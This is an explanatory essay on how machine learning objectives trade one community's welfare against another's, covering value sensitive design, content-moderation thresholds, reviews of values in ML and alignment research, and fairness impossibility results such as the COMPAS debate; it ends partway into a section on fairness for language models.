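# Value trade-offs between communities in machine learning systems

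## How choosing an objective can favour one community over another

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by hand. Its builders choose an objective, a quantity that training or later tuning should make as large or as small as possible. A navigation app might minimise driving time, and a shopping site might maximise purchases. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025) describes the general form as variables *x* that the designers can change, constraints that rule out some choices, and an objective function *f(x)* that assigns a number to each remaining choice. The computer searches for the best *x*. Anything left out of both *f(x)* and the constraints has no influence on the result, however much it matters to somebody.

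Communities that share a system often want different things from it, so an objective that suits one can hurt another, even if nobody intends it. A company that maximises its users' average satisfaction is also deciding how much a small group's loss counts, probably without having discussed it.

### Values, communities and stakeholders

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) uses "value" to mean "what a person or group of people consider important in life", with examples ranging from friendship and clean air to morning tea. This includes what people consider important in how a system behaves, such as that it not interfere with their jokes. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) gives a later definition that adds a focus on ethics and morality, which may exclude morning tea.

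A community is a set of people who share norms, practices or interests, such as a congregation or the regulars of a forum. Studies seldom measure communities directly. They record gender, race or age instead, because questionnaires can collect these, but a demographic group is only a rough proxy for a community.

Direct stakeholders use a system or work with its output, while indirect stakeholders feel its effects without using it. Friedman and colleagues point out that designers of electronic medical records often thought about the hospitals, doctors and insurers who would use the records, and too little about patients' privacy. Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder of something, so the founders' rule of thumb is to put first the people whom a system affects strongly, and large groups whom it affects somewhat. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) objects that this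 leaves the ranking to the researcher's discretion, and that unchecked intuitions about whom to include have caused severe harm, often to communities already marginalised. The objection is fair, though a designer with limited time still has to rank people. *Challenges*, a design guide from Northeastern University, at least makes one consideration explicit: the values of a minority may deserve priority over those of the majority where the minority would suffer severely.

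These definitions come from value sensitive design, a method for building technology around human values that Batya Friedman and others at the University of Washington have developed since the 1990s. It was arguably the first tradition to study tensions between stakeholders' values systematically, though its founders credit four older fields, including computer ethics and participatory design, in which future users help design their tools. Designers who use the method alternate between reasoning about whom a system will affect and which values are at stake, interviewing or observing those people, and examining which values a technical feature makes easier or harder to uphold. Critics find the method better at uncovering conflicts than at settling them. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (Kegalle, Salim and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such complaints, including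 one by Manders-Huits that the method lacks a structured ethical framework for resolving conflicts.

### Conflicts between values, between communities and within one

"Value conflict" can mean at least three things, and one study of a camera and screen illustrates all of them. In *The Watcher and the Watched*, Friedman, Kahn and colleagues (2006) wanted to know whether a screen could give some of the psychological benefits of a real view. They mounted a high-definition camera on a university building, pointed it at a plaza with a fountain, and showed the live picture on a 50-inch screen that covered an office window.

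The camera's view of the plaza may be good for an office worker's wellbeing, but it takes away some privacy. These two values can conflict even for one person, such as an office worker who enjoys the screen all morning and crosses the plaza at lunch. The camera also creates a conflict between two groups, because the people in the office get the view while the people in the plaza appear in it without having been asked.

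The people in the plaza also disagreed among themselves. Of the 750 people the researchers surveyed there, 22% thought the display violated their privacy (27% of the women and 17% of the men). More of them, 57% of the women and 35% of the men, said it was not all right to show the picture in an apartment in Tokyo. Interviews with a further 120 people suggest that opinions differed between the office and the plaza mainly among men. None of the men watching the screen in the office objected to the Tokyo apartment, compared with 27% of the men in the plaza, while women objected at about the same rate in both places (53% and 50%). Each of these percentages is based on about 15 people, so 27% is four men, but the difference between the two groups of men held across all seven questions about where the picture might be shown.

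The remedy depends on who holds the conflicting values. If everyone wants both a view and some privacy, a blurred picture may leave everyone better off. If one group wants the view and another wants the privacy, blurring gives the second group privacy by taking some of the view from the first, and someone has to justify that exchange. Where a community disagrees internally, consulting a few members will not reveal a shared position, because there isn't one.

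### One comment filter, two communities

A hypothetical example can quantify the trade-off between communities. A website uses an automatic filter to remove abusive comments. Community A makes up 80% of its users and Community B the other 20%. Members of Community B use reclaimed slurs among themselves, which are insults once aimed at them that they now use to express solidarity. A strict setting removes nearly every comment that contains a slur. A lenient setting removes comments with slurs only if they look hostile for other reasons, and it lets more abuse through. Suppose we can score, from 0 to 1, how well each setting serves the members of each community.

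| Setting | Community A (80%) | Community B (20%) | Average over users | Worst-off community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Lenient | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.6 |

If the objective is the average over users, the strict setting is better. Its average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, compared with 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 for the lenient setting. A different rule, applied to the same figures, picks the setting with the higher score for its worst-off community. This rule favours the lenient setting, where the lowest score is 0.6, compared with 0.2 under the strict setting.

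The two rules differ in how they treat a welfare weight, meaning how much a gain to one group counts against an equal gain to another. Call A's weight *w* and B's weight 1 − *w*. Strict wins on the weighted average if

0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) > 0.6*w* + 0.9(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to 0.3*w* > 0.7(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.7. Going from lenient to strict gives A 0.3 and costs B 0.7, so A's gain has to count for more than 7/3 as much as an equal gain to B. The plain average meets that condition because it counts every user equally, which sets *w* at A's share of the population, 0.8. Were B to grow past 30% of users, the same average would favour lenient. Counting the two communities equally (*w* = 0.5) favours lenient already, 0.75 to 0.55. So does counting each member of B a little more than 1.7 times as heavily as each member of A.

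Anyone who picks the strict setting under a weighted average therefore acts as if *w* were above 0.7, even if they never wrote down a weight. Researchers can use the same reasoning to estimate weights from records of real decisions. But if a team never measured how the filter served B, its choice shows ignorance, not necessarily low regard for B. The scores must also be comparable, so that 0.2 means an equally bad experience for A and B. If B's loss is really twice as large as the score suggests, the effect is the same as doubling B's weight, and researchers cannot easily distinguish the two with a satisfaction survey.

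The example also offers only two settings, which may make the dilemma look starker than it is. Suppose a moderate setting gave A 0.8 and B 0.7. It would beat both the strict and lenient settings on the average (0.78) and on the worst-off rule (0.7). This possibility shows why Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat value conflicts as constraints on the design space before treating them as either/or choices. Some conflict would remain, since A would still prefer strict and B would still prefer lenient.

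The example also assigns everyone in B the same view, but Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found little agreement among members of the same community about which posts containing slurs to report.

### Five ways in which serving one group costs another

The comment filter harms B by using **one threshold for all**. A classifier scores each comment for how likely it is to be abusive, and the site removes any comment that scores above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more abuse but also deletes more harmless comments. If A's members suffer mostly from abuse that the filter misses, and B's mostly from wrongful deletions, then lowering it helps A and harms B, even though the same rule applies to everyone. Practitioners interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) recognised the problem. One noted that every algorithm has some false positives and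 some false negatives, and another urged care about the consequences when systems "flatten a decision across all groups".

Before anyone sets a threshold, engineers usually combine people's judgments of example comments into **pooled labels**, which serve as one training set or one removal decision. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) simulated how the make-up of the pool affects moderation. They used the judgments of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and drew simulated teams of 20 moderators from these people. For each comment that anyone on the team had rated, they picked one of its raters on the team at random, and that person's judgment decided whether the comment stayed. They then measured how much the removals reduced the toxicity each group perceived. As the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from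 22.5% to 12%. Women asked for removal only slightly more often than men overall (33% against 30% of the time), so a small average gap can hide a larger disagreement about which comments should be removed.

A majority vote can serve a small group worse than letting one random labeller decide. Suppose a fifth of the labellers come from B and all of them disagree with everyone else about a comment. B's view prevails 20% of the time if one random labeller decides, but only about 6% of the time if five vote and the majority wins. In Chen and Lee's simulation, lesbian, gay and bisexual users caught up with other users under single decisions once about 40% of the pool was lesbian, gay or bisexual. Under majority-of-five voting, that took roughly 70%. Black users had the least protection in all four of the pools modelled on real populations, even though Black respondents asked for removal more often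 than white ones. The simulation did not measure any actual platform, and it held platform rules fixed to isolate the effect of who judges. The voting results also rely on estimates of how people would have judged comments they never saw.

Sometimes no threshold would help, because the system measures the wrong thing for one of the groups. Filters can't measure harm directly, so they use a measurable proxy, usually wording. A proxy that fits one group better than another serves that group better. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that wording fails in two directions for the same reason. Filters over-flag harmless speech in some dialects, and they miss real harm in languages for which developers have little training data. In both cases, the wording doesn't match what the speaker is doing with it. If a friendly remark and a hostile one get the same score, any threshold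 lets both through or removes both. The paper concludes that anyone who repairs one kind of error has to check how the repair affected the other.

When a good is scarce, a system that predicts everyone's preferences perfectly may still have to disappoint someone. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) points out that recommending a hit song to one listener doesn't make it less available or attractive to the next, whereas recommending an appealing vacancy to one job applicant may mean stiffer competition for another. Suppose a job site sends vacancies to whoever is most likely to click, and members of one community spend more time online and click more. They hear of the good jobs first, and other people lose chances they may never learn existed. Sellers in an online shop face the same problem, because only one product can have the top line of the page.

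The last mechanism is **effects on people who do not use the system**. Economists call these externalities, costs or benefits that fall on third parties. Nokhiz and colleagues write them into the objective. In place of the insiders' cost *f*(*x*) alone, the system should minimise

*f*(*x*) + γ*E*⁻(*x*) − δ*E*⁺(*x*),

where *E*⁻ is the harm to outsiders, *E*⁺ the benefit to them, and γ and δ are weights above zero. An ordinary objective leaves both terms out. That is the same as setting γ to zero, so that no amount of harm to outsiders can change the answer.

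Navigation apps are the standard example. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (2025) describes how they send long-distance drivers off the main roads to save time, sometimes a negligible amount. When thousands of drivers take these detours, they bring jams, noise and exhaust to residential streets and endanger children outside schools. *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018) observes that making the app fairer to its users would not help the residents. Waze, a popular navigation app, has no explicit way of getting feedback from people who live along its routes but do not use it. *POTs* (2018) notes that heavy use of such apps can also worsen congestion for all drivers, including the apps' users.

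It is less clear how often navigation apps send traffic onto quiet streets. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from several leading services, and found that the apps mostly pushed traffic onto big roads. As the share of drivers following an app went from none to all, the share of carbon dioxide emissions on highways and main arteries rose from about 18% to 36% in Florence, from 10% to 26% in Milan and from 26% to 34% in Rome. In these cities, the burden would fall mostly on people who live beside main roads. But the study used routes for typical traffic, not live conditions, and could not include Waze. Its results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a crash blocks the motorway and the apps send drivers down the same side street.

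### When separate settings remove the conflict

The simplest way to resolve the comment-filter dilemma is to give each community its own filter setting. If A gets the strict setting and B the lenient one, both communities score 0.9, and no one has to choose a welfare weight because neither community gains at the other's expense. Separate treatment can also solve the problem of pooled labels, if engineers train a separate model on each community's judgments, and of a badly fitting proxy, if they can find a better one for the group it fails.

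Giving each person their own setting depends on two conditions. First, the system has to know which setting each person wants. Guessing from demographics is risky when members of a community disagree with each other, so it is safer to let people choose for themselves. Second, one person's setting must not change what happens to anyone else, which is a harder condition to meet.

Giving each community its own filter setting works if communities A and B read separate forums. It fails if they write in the same comment thread and the filter deletes comments, because deleting a comment for A also removes it for B, and keeping it for B leaves it visible to A. The site can avoid part of this problem by keeping filtered comments and showing them only to people on the lenient setting. Some conflict remains. Members of A may object to a slur being public at all, even if they don't have to see it, and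 members of B may find that most people in the thread no longer see their comments.

Communities can't each have their own objective when they share a single outcome, such as who fills one vacancy or how much traffic uses a residential road. A navigation app can let each driver choose between the fastest route and a quieter one. But the traffic past a family's bedroom depends on what all the drivers choose, and the app has no setting that lets the family state a preference.

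## What reviews of the research literature find, and where the gap lies

Somebody chose the objective of every system described so far, and reading what such people publish is one way to learn what they care about. *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reports a manual analysis of 100 papers for this purpose.

### Values in 100 highly cited papers

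They took the most cited papers of 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, because they wanted papers that influence other researchers rather than typical ones. They read each abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every value that a sentence presented as a merit. "Value" here means a property that people consider desirable in a thing of that kind, as speed is in an antelope. The study therefore covers what researchers prize in their own work, which is narrower than what people consider important in life. The team set out to look for seven ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they found them.

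Of the 100 papers, 96% presented performance as a merit, 89% generalisation (working well on new data or tasks), 88% building on past work, 85% quantitative evidence, 84% efficiency and 77% novelty. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. While 68% named no societal need that the work might meet, only 4% argued rigorously for such a link. Two papers raised possible harms, and one of those only mentioned them.

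Some of these omissions are harmless. One of the 100 papers is about a fast way to project a vector onto a geometric shape, and it's hard to say which community that could hurt. But the sample also included papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images, and these contained no discussion of harms either.

The finding about performance matters most for trade-offs between communities. The papers almost always measured performance as the share of correct predictions, with every example counting equally, and Birhane and colleagues found no discussion of alternatives. Suppose 80% of the test examples come from Community A and 20% from Community B, and a model gets 95% of A's right and 70% of B's. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. A new model gets 98% of A's right and 62% of B's, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.908. The new model counts as an improvement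 on this measure, although its accuracy for B is eight percentage points lower. The plain average again weights B's welfare by B's share, in this case its share of the test data.

Two people independently annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of the decisions about sentences. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only moderate for the values in each paper (0.45) but higher for societal need (0.60) and possible harms (0.79), so those two counts are fairly solid. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that the dominant values help to concentrate power in large companies and elite universities. The share of papers with a corporate author rose from 24% to 55% between the two periods, which fits their conclusion but would also fit a simpler explanation, that companies hired many of the best researchers.

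Conference rules have changed since then. NeurIPS now has authors complete a checklist, which *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces. One item is whether the paper discusses negative impacts on society, and the examples given include technology whose decisions unfairly affect specific groups. The justification in *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events* (2026) is one sentence: "There is no societal impact of the work performed." This single example doesn't show how common such answers are, but it does suggest that a checklist can get authors to address harms without producing much discussion of them.

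### Trends in 226,600 abstracts

Reading by hand doesn't scale far beyond a hundred papers. In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) automated the search for values in 226,600 abstracts published between 2013 and 2022. They chose ten values, including performance, novelty, usability, societal implications, and a single category for fairness, bias, privacy and ethics. Two team members labelled 1,032 sentences, and the team then built classifiers that recognise each value by its typical vocabulary. On about 310 sentences held back for testing, the classifiers' F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. F1 is high only if a classifier finds most of the relevant sentences and wrongly flags few others. The test set is small, so the scores for rarer values depend on only a few examples.

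In the subfields closest to AI (robotics, computer vision, language processing and machine learning), seven of the ten values became more frequent over the decade. Fields that combine computing with another discipline put more emphasis on openness, performance and understanding. Theorists wrote less about simplicity, and researchers on traditional computer systems showed no notable trend. The most likely explanation for seven values rising together is that authors have learned to advertise the merits of their work more explicitly, and Jiang and colleagues interpret the rise in much the same way.

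Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling too, and rejected it because it missed new values and favoured those that are easy to spot. The two results are compatible, since Jiang and colleagues looked for ten values they had already defined. But their scheme doesn't record whose values a paper serves. "Fair to all users" and "fair to speakers of one dialect" would both count as fairness, so even a steep rise in that category would be little evidence about conflicts between communities.

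A more basic limit of both studies is that a paper's wording need not match what its system does. A team can write about fairness and still release a filter that deletes Community B's jokes, while a team that never mentions B can build a filter that serves B well because it happened to collect varied data. Researchers write conference papers partly to win over reviewers, which is why Birhane and colleagues treat the papers as a guide to what the field rewards. Papers are a good guide to that, but a poor one to how a system affects the people who live with it, which someone has to learn by testing the system or talking to those people.

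### Conflicts in recommender systems and medical AI

Leaving values unstated does more harm when several groups depend on one system. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, examine this problem in recommender systems, the software that picks songs, products or jobs for people. Their paper grew out of a 2024 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany. In their hypothetical example, a music service affects listeners, artists, labels, songwriters who earn royalties and the owners of concert venues. The service may earn more by favouring popular songs, which may make lesser-known artists harder to find.

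Burke and colleagues argue that anyone who evaluates such a system should begin with what each group values in it, which they say is "treated implicitly or not at all in most prior work". This description of prior work is the judgment of ten specialists, not a count, but they give good reasons to believe it. The usual research datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except consumers, and companies are reluctant to discuss whose other interests they weigh. Spotify is a partial exception because it acknowledges, at the bottom of its page on recommendations, that commercial considerations may influence some of them.

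Writers on medical AI discuss conflict more openly. In *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, Victor and Bélisle-Pipon (2024) screened 2,568 studies, kept 115 and found 44 value conflicts in them, which they sort into three categories. A navigation aid for people with dementia creates a personal conflict because most users would want both the freedom to roam the city and the safety of being kept away from four-lane roads. Interpersonal or intercommunal conflicts arise between people or groups. For example, radiologists might want an algorithm whose reasoning they can inspect, while patients might prefer the most accurate one, even if nobody can explain it. In a definitional conflict, people use the same word for different things. Two groups might both approve of a system that promotes health but disagree about what it should do, because one defines health as the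 absence of disease and the other as the ability to pursue one's vital goals.

The studies they reviewed propose three kinds of response:

- **More theory.** A designer can adopt an ethical theory that ranks the values. One proposal builds on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's work on capabilities, meaning the valuable things a person is able to do or be. It would favour freedom for the person with dementia if freedom did more for those capabilities than safety did. The trouble is that anyone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept its verdict.
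- **More evidence.** A designer can ask the people affected. One team used citizens' juries, in which members of the public learn about a question and deliberate, to weigh accuracy against explanations. This tells the designer what informed people want, but it doesn't settle whether they ought to get it.
- **Avoiding the conflict.** If a hospital wants explanations only so that it can hold someone accountable, it may be able to secure accountability through its procedures and keep the more accurate algorithm. The dementia aid could also come with looser and stricter settings, although someone who wants both freedom and safety may find that no setting gives enough of either.

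Victor and Bélisle-Pipon suspect that conflicts between people are the most common kind, but they don't say how many of the 44 conflicts are of that kind. Their radiology example is imagined, and they warn that it may be too simple. The conflict discussed most often, in 16 of the 115 papers, was between accuracy and transparency, and researchers can discuss it at length without asking which group wants accuracy and which wants transparency.

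### Do researchers leave values unstated?

People who say this literature has a gap may mean that researchers leave values unstated, neglect conflicts between values, or neglect conflicts between communities. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

Researchers do state some values, since 96% of Birhane's sample advertised performance, but they tend not to say whose values they have in mind. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. In 79% of the papers, researchers neither defined nor described values. In 82%, they used preferences as a stand-in, typically by having a person or another model pick the better of two outputs. In 91%, they named no particular group whose values the system should follow. OpenAI's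 researchers were an exception. When they taught GPT-3 to follow instructions, they wrote that they had aligned it to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and themselves.

The percentages are imprecise because the annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and little more often than chance would predict on whether it treated values as individual or collective. Their judgments about preferences (86% agreement) and about naming a group (80%) were more consistent. The sample ends in 2024. Birhane is an author of both this study and the earlier one, so this study isn't a fully independent confirmation.

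Philosophers have largely stopped arguing about whether machine learning involves values. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* assumes that it does and finds that the literature gives little guidance on why some values should prevail over others. Researchers often acknowledge that values are involved, but they seldom say whose values they are.

### Do researchers neglect conflicts between values?

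Researchers have studied these conflicts at length but lack an agreed way to resolve them. Besides the medical literature, there is a review of methods that balance two ideas of fairness, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026). Individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly, and group fairness requires some outcome, such as the approval rate, to be similar across groups. Many of the methods let an engineer choose how much of one to give up for the other. The review finds little guidance on how to make that choice or fit it to legal and social constraints. Some of the researchers it covers doubt that the two ideas really conflict and attribute the apparent conflict to data distorted by existing inequities.

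### Do researchers neglect conflicts between communities?

In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers published up to November 2023. Most dealt with alignment between only two agents, such as one system and one person, where trade-offs between communities cannot arise. McKinlay and colleagues warn that a system that combines many people's values might trade one group's safety or privacy for another group's profit or power. They call for research on how different ways of combining values affect different stakeholders.

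Since then, work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make a model serve people with differing values, has grown quickly. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026) review more than 60 methods in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs* and mention dedicated workshops at major conferences. They believed their survey, posted in March 2026, was the first devoted entirely to the subject. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests how well models align with particular communities. Mainstream practice has changed less. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), the usual training methods still aim mostly at people's average preferences.

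Researchers do, then, study disagreement between groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026 and distinguished three goals. Asked whether a city should have more car-free streets, a model might cover the range of views that people hold, argue from a perspective that the user specifies, or give each answer as often as people in some population would. Researchers specified both a goal and a group of real people whose judgments define success in only 29 of the 70 works. Some of these works pursued several combinations of goal and group, so the table below adds up to 38.

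| Goal of the model | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cover the range of views | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow a specified perspective | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Match how often people give each answer | 3 | 10 | 5 |

The column matters because a model can predict a population's overall answers correctly while misrepresenting the groups within it. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts 50% overall, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

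Even the studies in the right-hand column usually examine how faithfully a model represents a group, not what the group loses when the model serves somebody else. A model could flawlessly describe the views of cyclists and shopkeepers on car-free streets, and the city would still have to decide whether to close the street to cars. In 16 of the 38 entries, the goal is for a model to follow a specified perspective. This is close to giving each community its own setting, which avoids the conflict only where people don't share the outcome. *LIVS* (2025), a dataset of community judgments about the design of public spaces, concerns a shared outcome and warns that a single model may be unable to reconcile all the local perspectives.

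The claim therefore holds only in a narrower form, that few researchers trace a design choice that serves one community to a measured loss in another. Chen and Lee did so in a simulation, where they changed the share of men among moderators and calculated how much protection women lost. None of these reviewers counted such studies, so it's hard to say how rare they are. Some may also have been missed because they use other terms. McKinlay and colleagues point out that researchers on multi-agent systems have long studied how groups arrive at shared norms, often without calling it value alignment, so a search for that phrase would miss those studies.

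## What mathematics shows about error rates and fairness between groups

Researchers rarely trace one community's gain to another's measured loss, but when a system sorts people into two categories, part of the connection follows from arithmetic. American courts use risk scores to help decide bail, parole and, in some states, sentences. A defendant who will not reoffend wants the tool to wrongly label few people high risk. Someone a released defendant might rob wants it to miss few reoffenders. A judge wants "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant.

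Different people care about different measures of a tool that predicts reoffending. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, was biased against Black defendants. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that the label was about equally reliable for both groups. The figures for Broward County, Florida, in the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2016) support both claims. In the table below, the last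 row follows from the other three.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 62% | 59% |

### Why the numbers cannot all match

Chouldechova (2017), in the longer *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the pattern with one equation. Take a group of *N* people of whom a share *p*, the base rate, will reoffend. The tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false alarms, so multiplying the two gives the number of false alarms. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives

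FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

A hypothetical tool predicts reoffending in two neighbourhoods with 1,000 defendants each. The base rate is 0.5 in Eastside and 0.2 in Westside, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. In Eastside it correctly flags 400 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 100 of the other 500 people, so the FPR is 20%. In Westside it correctly flags 160 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly flags 40 of the other 800 people, so the FPR is 5%. A defendant who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Eastside as in Westside, even though the tool has the same PPV and FNR in both places.

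If base rates differ, a tool can match all three numbers across groups only if it raises no false alarms. Otherwise at least one number must differ, but the equation doesn't determine by how much. In the COMPAS data, the difference in base rates alone would make the Black FPR about 1.6 times the white FPR. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mainly because the tool flagged 72% of Black reoffenders and only 52% of white ones.

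*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result about three conditions for scores between 0 and 1. Calibration within groups means that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the negative class means that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class means the same for reoffenders. All three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

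The proof is short. Call the average score of non-reoffenders *x* and that of reoffenders *y*. Balance makes *x* and *y* the same in Eastside and Westside, and calibration makes each neighbourhood's average score equal its base rate:

0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 in Eastside,

0.8*x* + 0.2*y* = 0.2 in Westside.

The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction. The argument applies to any method of producing the scores, whether by a parole board or an algorithm.

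Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it comes close to one of the exceptions. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) nonetheless finds that many models can meet slightly relaxed criteria. The two findings are compatible because "close" in the theorem means gaps that shrink towards zero, while a practitioner may tolerate gaps of several percentage points. At the COMPAS base rates, if the tool had an FPR of 33% and an FNR of 38% in both groups, its PPV would be about 66% for Black defendants and 55% for white ones. Courts might disagree about whether an 11-point gap is acceptable.

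*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that passes every fairness test on a finite checklist, however long, still fails some other test. This is true even when the groups have equal base rates. But the failed test may concern a difference that nobody cares about, so the theorem is a better argument against certifying models as fair than evidence that they harm anyone.

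### Who gains and who loses when the gap closes

Suppose a court wants Eastside and Westside to have the same false positive rate. It could withdraw three in four of Eastside's high-risk labels at random, which would keep the PPV at 0.8. Or it could lower the cut-off for Westside until 20% of non-reoffenders there are labelled high-risk, as in Eastside.

| | Eastside false alarms (of 500) | Eastside reoffenders missed (of 500) | Westside false alarms (of 800) | Westside reoffenders missed (of 200) |
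| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original tool | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Withdraw Eastside labels | 25 | 400 | 40 | 40 |
| Lower Westside cut-off | 100 | 100 | 160 | 0 to 40 |

Withdrawing labels spares 75 Eastsiders a false alarm, but the court misses 300 more reoffenders. If their victims live nearby, Eastside also suffers much of that harm, so the conflict is partly between Eastsiders.

Raising the cut-off for Eastside would do less damage than withdrawing labels at random, because it removes the least certain labels first. But "high risk" would then be stronger evidence in Eastside, where the PPV would be above 0.8, than in Westside, where it would be 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that such a difference gives a decision-maker a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

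Lowering the Westside cut-off is harder to defend. It puts the label on another 120 people there who will not reoffend, without reducing false alarms in Eastside. The court identifies at most 40 more reoffenders, and Westside's PPV falls to 56% or lower.

All this assumes that the label brings a penalty. Chouldechova notes that some tools, such as one US federal courts use after conviction, are meant to direct people towards help in reducing their risk. If "high risk" brought a place on a treatment programme, the Eastsiders with the most reason to complain would be the 400 whom the court missed.

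A more accurate tool reduces the conflict without moving it from one group to the other. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, show this for any score that is calibrated over the whole population. They add up the departures from calibration within groups and from balance between groups, with weights that depend on how many people of both groups are affected. The total always equals

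mean squared error × (the group's share of reoffenders − its share of non-reoffenders).

Eastsiders are 71% of the reoffenders in the example and 38% of the non-reoffenders, so the second factor is 0.33. Halving the squared error halves the total. On the COMPAS data, standard methods for making predictions fairer tended to reduce one kind of unfairness while increasing another, and they also raised the total by making the predictions less accurate. However, unfairness towards one group can cancel unfairness towards the other in the total, so a small total doesn't guarantee that either group faces little unfairness.

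### Can a stricter fairness rule hurt both groups?

A lender that approves 60% of men and 50% of women could narrow the gap by approving 52% and 48%, but both groups would then get fewer loans. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, argue that a common way of training fair classifiers can have results like this. They study a linear support vector machine, which separates applicants with a flat boundary, and measure a group's welfare by the share of its members on the favourable side. The fairness constraint limits the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary to at most a tolerance *ε*, so a smaller *ε* makes the constraint stricter.

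As the fairness tolerance *ε* shrinks, the model's decision boundary moves. Until it passes an applicant, no decision changes, so both groups are as well off as before and only the lender loses, because the model fits its data slightly worse. When the boundary passes one applicant, that applicant's group gains or loses one approval and the other group is unaffected. If the group loses an approval, the stricter rule leaves that group and the lender worse off and benefits nobody.

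Both groups end up worse off only if the constraint tightens enough to move the boundary past several people and each group loses more approvals than it gains. Hu and Chen warn in their abstract that stricter constraints can harm both groups, but their step-by-step result covers a loss to one group at a time. That result is enough for their main theorem that always preferring the stricter constraint conflicts with the Pareto principle. Under this principle, a planner should not choose an option if everyone likes another at least as much and someone likes it more.

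They also tested the idea on the Adult dataset, census records often used to predict income. As the constraint tightened, the share of favourable decisions rose and fell for both women and men. The 2019 paper appears to count applicants as misclassified once they enter the margin, a band on either side of the boundary, although someone inside the band can still be on the correct side. Some decisions may therefore change at a different *ε* from the one shown. The general argument still holds, because a moving boundary can take approvals away under either way of counting, but it gives no estimate of how often fairness constraints do harm in practice.

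### Language models have no single task

Comparing error rates requires a defined outcome, a population and a list of groups. A court's risk tool has all three, but a chatbot that drafts emails, gives medical information and screens job applicants does not. The 2025 revision of *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes each of the usual fairness criteria intractable for general-purpose language models, even on its own.

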